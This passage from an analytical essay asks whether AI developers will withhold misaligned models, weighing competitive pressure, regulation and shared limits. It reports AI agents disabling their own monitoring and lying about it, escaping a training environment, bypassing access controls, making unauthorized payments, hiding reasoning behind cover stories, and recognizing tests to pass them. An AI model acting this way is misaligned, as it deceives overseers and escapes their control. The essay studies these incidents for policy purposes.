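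The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up related profits. It also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. That would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The attack happened during internal testing, so a law covering only public releases would not have prevented it.

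### The case against stronger rules

Three proposals before Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding federal safety standards for developers. None had become law by early December 2026.

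One objection to a three-month review is that it delays release. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so the review would have lasted longer than the gap between them. During a delay, users go without the model's benefits, including help finding security flaws before attackers do. Anthropic said the June order affected a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

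Officials may also misjudge the evidence. NHTSA missed the General Motors defect for years, even though the correct explanation was in its files. The tests of GPT-6 Astra would be harder to judge, since even specialists found them inconclusive. But governments can acquire expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute found misbehavior in Astra that most of OpenAI's own tests had not detected.

The June order most strongly supports the fear of arbitrary use. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and the government removed its products based on unpublished evidence. That doesn't prove retaliation, and ITPro reports that Jassy had raised concerns about advanced models in general. But a company can't easily defend itself against an unwritten standard. Published criteria, written evidence and a quick appeal would reduce this danger, though the regulator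 would still need the staff and time to test the models properly.

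## Can developers be relied on to stop if they find serious misalignment?

AI developers will sometimes stop if they find serious misalignment, but probably not every time. They have accepted costly delays after their models attacked real systems, but they are much less certain to stop over a test result they can't confidently interpret while a rival is close behind. Even if they withhold a misaligned model from the public, they may still use it themselves, which leaves part of the danger in place.

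### From other industries to AI

The argument for doubting developers has three steps:

1. Organizations often release products despite known problems.
2. AI developers face similar or stronger pressures to release.
3. Finding serious misalignment will therefore not reliably prevent a release on its own.

Organizations often release products with minor known faults. Whether they often do so with serious faults is unclear, because products that firms held back leave almost no trace. But firms sometimes sell products with a dangerous fault they have documented, as General Motors and Takata did, so detection does not reliably prevent release, though it could still prevent it most of the time.

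In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

In some ways this pressure is stronger than in older industries. A car model sells for years, so a three-month delay costs its maker a small part of its sales. An AI model may lead the market for only a few months, so its developer could lose the whole lead through the same delay. Governments also have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) points to countries' growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

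A developer that can quickly replace a model on its own servers has less reason than a car maker to hide a fault after release, but this ability also encourages it to release early.

The conclusion follows only if AI developers respond to pressure much as other firms have. There are good arguments both for expecting more restraint from them and for expecting less.

### The case for more restraint

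Misalignment can hurt a developer's own staff and owners. A car maker's executives are a tiny fraction of the people who drive its cars, but a misaligned model may first cause damage inside the company that built it. The firm in the earlier example would accept a $20 million delay only if it bore more than half of the possible harm, and a developer whose own people are at risk is more likely to bear that much.

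This motive weakens if executives expect a rival to release an equally dangerous model anyway. Holding back would then cost them sales without making them much safer.

AI companies also employ many people who look for alignment problems and are willing to object. At General Motors, a handful of engineers knew about the ignition switch, and those who later investigated the airbags didn't know what the others had done. A frontier developer would find it harder to keep a serious problem within such a small group. But noticing a problem doesn't give employees the power to stop a release. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

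Testing is central to AI development, so developers have more chances to find a problem early. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, it took unwanted actions that the company's usual pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, changed the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious problems over the next several weeks.

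OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, the same day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Although one part of the company had responded carefully, a worse failure still occurred in another part.

The recent pauses are the best evidence of restraint, because the companies gave something up to make them. Besides the pauses in August, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost", but it has not quantified that cost.

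Statements by the companies' leaders are weaker evidence, but some are unusually blunt. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another in September 2026, even if it meant less growth.

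Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, says his best guess is that OpenAI slowed down because its training methods were producing misalignment so obvious that the company could no longer pretend not to notice. If he is right, the pauses show that developers will stop for a problem they can't ignore, but not what they would do about a subtle one.

### The case for less restraint

Evidence of misalignment is often ambiguous. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI disclosed on October 20. In one, an agent making a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and it took this as a reason to suppress them. In the other, an agent moving a program removed its monitoring and then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

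OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks. It also said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. An agent's false denial looks like deception, but it could also be a mistaken account of what the agent had done. General Motors could measure whether its ignition switch met the specification, but nobody can measure a model's intentions in a comparable way. When the evidence supports both a mild and an alarming interpretation, managers with a launch date have a motive to prefer the mild one.

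Clean test results are also ambiguous if a model can recognize a test and behave well during it. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models are seriously misaligned, and a test catches 90% of the misaligned models that don't recognize it. Every sound model passes. If no model recognizes the test, 10 misaligned models pass along with 900 sound ones, so about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If half of the misaligned models recognize the test, those 50 pass along with 5 of the others. The share then rises to 55 in 955, or about 6%, but the developer sees the same passing grade in both situations.

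A developer can also remove a symptom without fixing its cause. Pachocki says that rewarding good behavior works well on average but depends on how many situations the training covers. He also says that a model whose reasoning seems well-intentioned may, after enough training on very hard goals, learn to distort that reasoning to reach them. According to Mills, people familiar with the most advanced internal models say that some have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

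When a model fails a test, is retrained, and then passes, releasing it looks responsible to managers. NASA had similar grounds for confidence in the shuttle's O-rings, because each repaired shuttle came back safely. Passing a second set of tests not used in the retraining would be better evidence that the repair had worked, though the model might recognize those tests too.

Developers discover some problems too late for restraint to help. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misalignment in its own models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI noticed them or made them public. It added four cases that week, all from June, and did not know about three of them until August or September.

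In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning included repeated questions about whether this was ethical. A second AI model grading the work did not consistently flag the behavior. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that when a grader misses successful cheating, the model still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat again.

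In another case, on June 26, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI discovered this in September, when customers were already using Sol. Even a company fully committed to holding back a misaligned model can't act on an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all training and testing of this kind, which should shorten such delays.

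Mistakes are more dangerous in AI than in other industries for two further reasons. Rivals are close, so a manager can honestly believe that waiting would change little. Some of the harm may also be irreversible. Pachocki expects AI systems to play a growing part in developing their successors, so a misaligned model could pass on its faults before anyone found them.

### Withheld models and internal use

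The release rate counts a model as held back if the developer keeps it for its own staff. That makes sense when the main danger comes from customers, such as criminals who want help with hacking, but less sense for misalignment, because a misaligned model can act against its developer's intentions wherever it runs. An unreleased prototype led the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing.

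Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of them thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff and outside researchers have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use and selling narrower products built on them, for example in science and mathematics.

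An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said that it might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

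Mills's sources are anonymous and the tests behind their fears are not public, so outsiders can't judge whether the models are as hard to control as the sources say. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But both companies' replies are consistent with the concern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also already said in August that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios.

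Internal use does have safety advantages. Fewer people have access, the company can watch them closely, and it can stop the work without disrupting customers. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model through internal use.

When a developer withholds a model from the public, outsiders have less chance to notice problems with it. Users quickly recognized the flattery in GPT-4o that OpenAI's tests had missed, which they could not have done if the model had stayed inside the company. The developer may also give an internal model more important work than a public one, such as writing security software or helping to train the next model. If the internal model is misaligned, its work could still harm people who never use it.

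### Ten decisions in a row

Even developers that usually hold back seriously misaligned models will probably fail to do so at some point if they face the decision often enough. Suppose a developer that finds serious misalignment has a 90% chance of holding the model back. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one. If ten such decisions are independent, the chance that all ten go right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The decisions could be made by ten developers, or by one developer with ten successive models. For a 90% chance that all ten go right, each would need about a 99% chance of going right.

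Real decisions are not independent, because developers can adopt the same standards and they watch one another's launches.

| Assumption | Chance that all ten decisions go right |
|---|---|
| Each decision is independent and goes right 90% of the time | 35% |
| Shared standards raise each independent decision to 98% | 82% |
| All ten depend on one shared test, which gives the right answer 90% of the time | 90% |
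| A race lowers each independent decision to 80% | 11% |

Shared standards can help by improving each developer's decision or by making the decisions succeed together. But if ten developers all rely on a single test that is wrong 10% of the time, all ten release a misaligned model whenever it is wrong. If they decided independently, each with a 10% chance of error, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion.

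A race can also turn one bad decision into several. Suppose the ten developers decide one after another, and each has a 90% chance of holding back if nobody has yet released a misaligned model, but only a 50% chance if someone has. The chance that all ten hold back is still 35%, but the average number of bad releases rises from 1 to about 2.4.

How much these failures matter depends on the scale of the harm and whether it can be repaired. Nine correct decisions out of ten might be tolerable if developers can withdraw a model and repair the damage. But if one misaligned model could do irreversible harm on a large scale, only the chance that all ten decisions are correct matters.

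### Proposals for more dependable restraint

People who doubt that developers would stop on their own want to leave less of the decision to them. Some developers support parts of this approach, though they usually want more say over how it would work.

Managers can set a stopping point more impartially before they have spent money on a model and promised it to customers. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants commitments like the current safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars". In November 2026 he proposed basing common limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8.

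Perplexity would let companies compare their progress on one scale, but it measures ability, not alignment. Developers could use a limit based on it to decide when to stop and look for misalignment, but not to predict whether they would find any. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Neither they nor Pachocki has said where that threshold should be.

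Defenders of flexibility argue that a fixed limit soon becomes outdated, as parts of OpenAI's framework did. Altman and Brockman want limits that can loosen as safety methods improve. That is sensible if someone other than the developer judges whether those methods have improved.

Pachocki suggests that independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce the safety bars, and he wants AI companies to check one another's safety claims. A developer can reply that it knows its models best and that outsiders rarely have time to learn enough. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could not reach a conclusion. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of the companies' efforts would depend partly on "how hard it is to verify alignment internally". If a developer's own staff can't verify alignment, outsiders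 may not be able to either.

Outsiders can still help with an ambiguous result, because they lose no sales if they take the alarming interpretation seriously. But they need enough access to form a view and some power to act on it. Anthropic followed Apollo's advice about the early version of Claude Opus 4, but could have ignored it.

Protected reporting would let an employee who sees a dangerous test result take it to a regulator or an independent board without risking dismissal. Andrew Harris had no such route at Microsoft, where the people who could act on his warning about the sign-in flaw declined to.

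Companies can answer that their staff already speak openly. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". That month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out the company's procedure for investigating and disclosing alignment problems, and OpenAI published six reports with it. This is more openness than Guidant or General Motors showed. But the framework is voluntary, and employees who post in public usually can't include confidential test results. The people who spoke to Mills did so anonymously, which suggests that at least some feared the consequences of being named. A protected channel would also bring in mistaken warnings, so the people receiving them would need the expertise to tell which were valid.

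An agreement among rival developers could remove the fear that a company that waits will lose its customers. Whether the agreement needs penalties depends on what each company would gain by breaking it. Suppose two developers have agreed to wait, and either could gain $4 billion in sales by going ahead alone but would expect $5 billion in harm to itself. Each would prefer to wait as long as the other did, so a way to verify that the other was waiting would be enough. If the gain were $8 billion instead, each would be tempted to cheat unless the penalty was more than $3 billion.

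According to Constantin, OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, but its proposal names nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules. Stanciuc reports that Altman has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. By that standard, a developer that finds serious misalignment should hold back whether or not its rivals have agreed to shared rules.

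Critics suspect that the companies would benefit too much from such an agreement. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers usually end up paying more. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big AI companies' request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. A leading company stands to gain from an agreement that preserves its lead.

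That interest is a reason to have someone other than the companies write the terms and check compliance, though it doesn't make the danger less real. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said the world does not yet have the technical means or institutions to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools.
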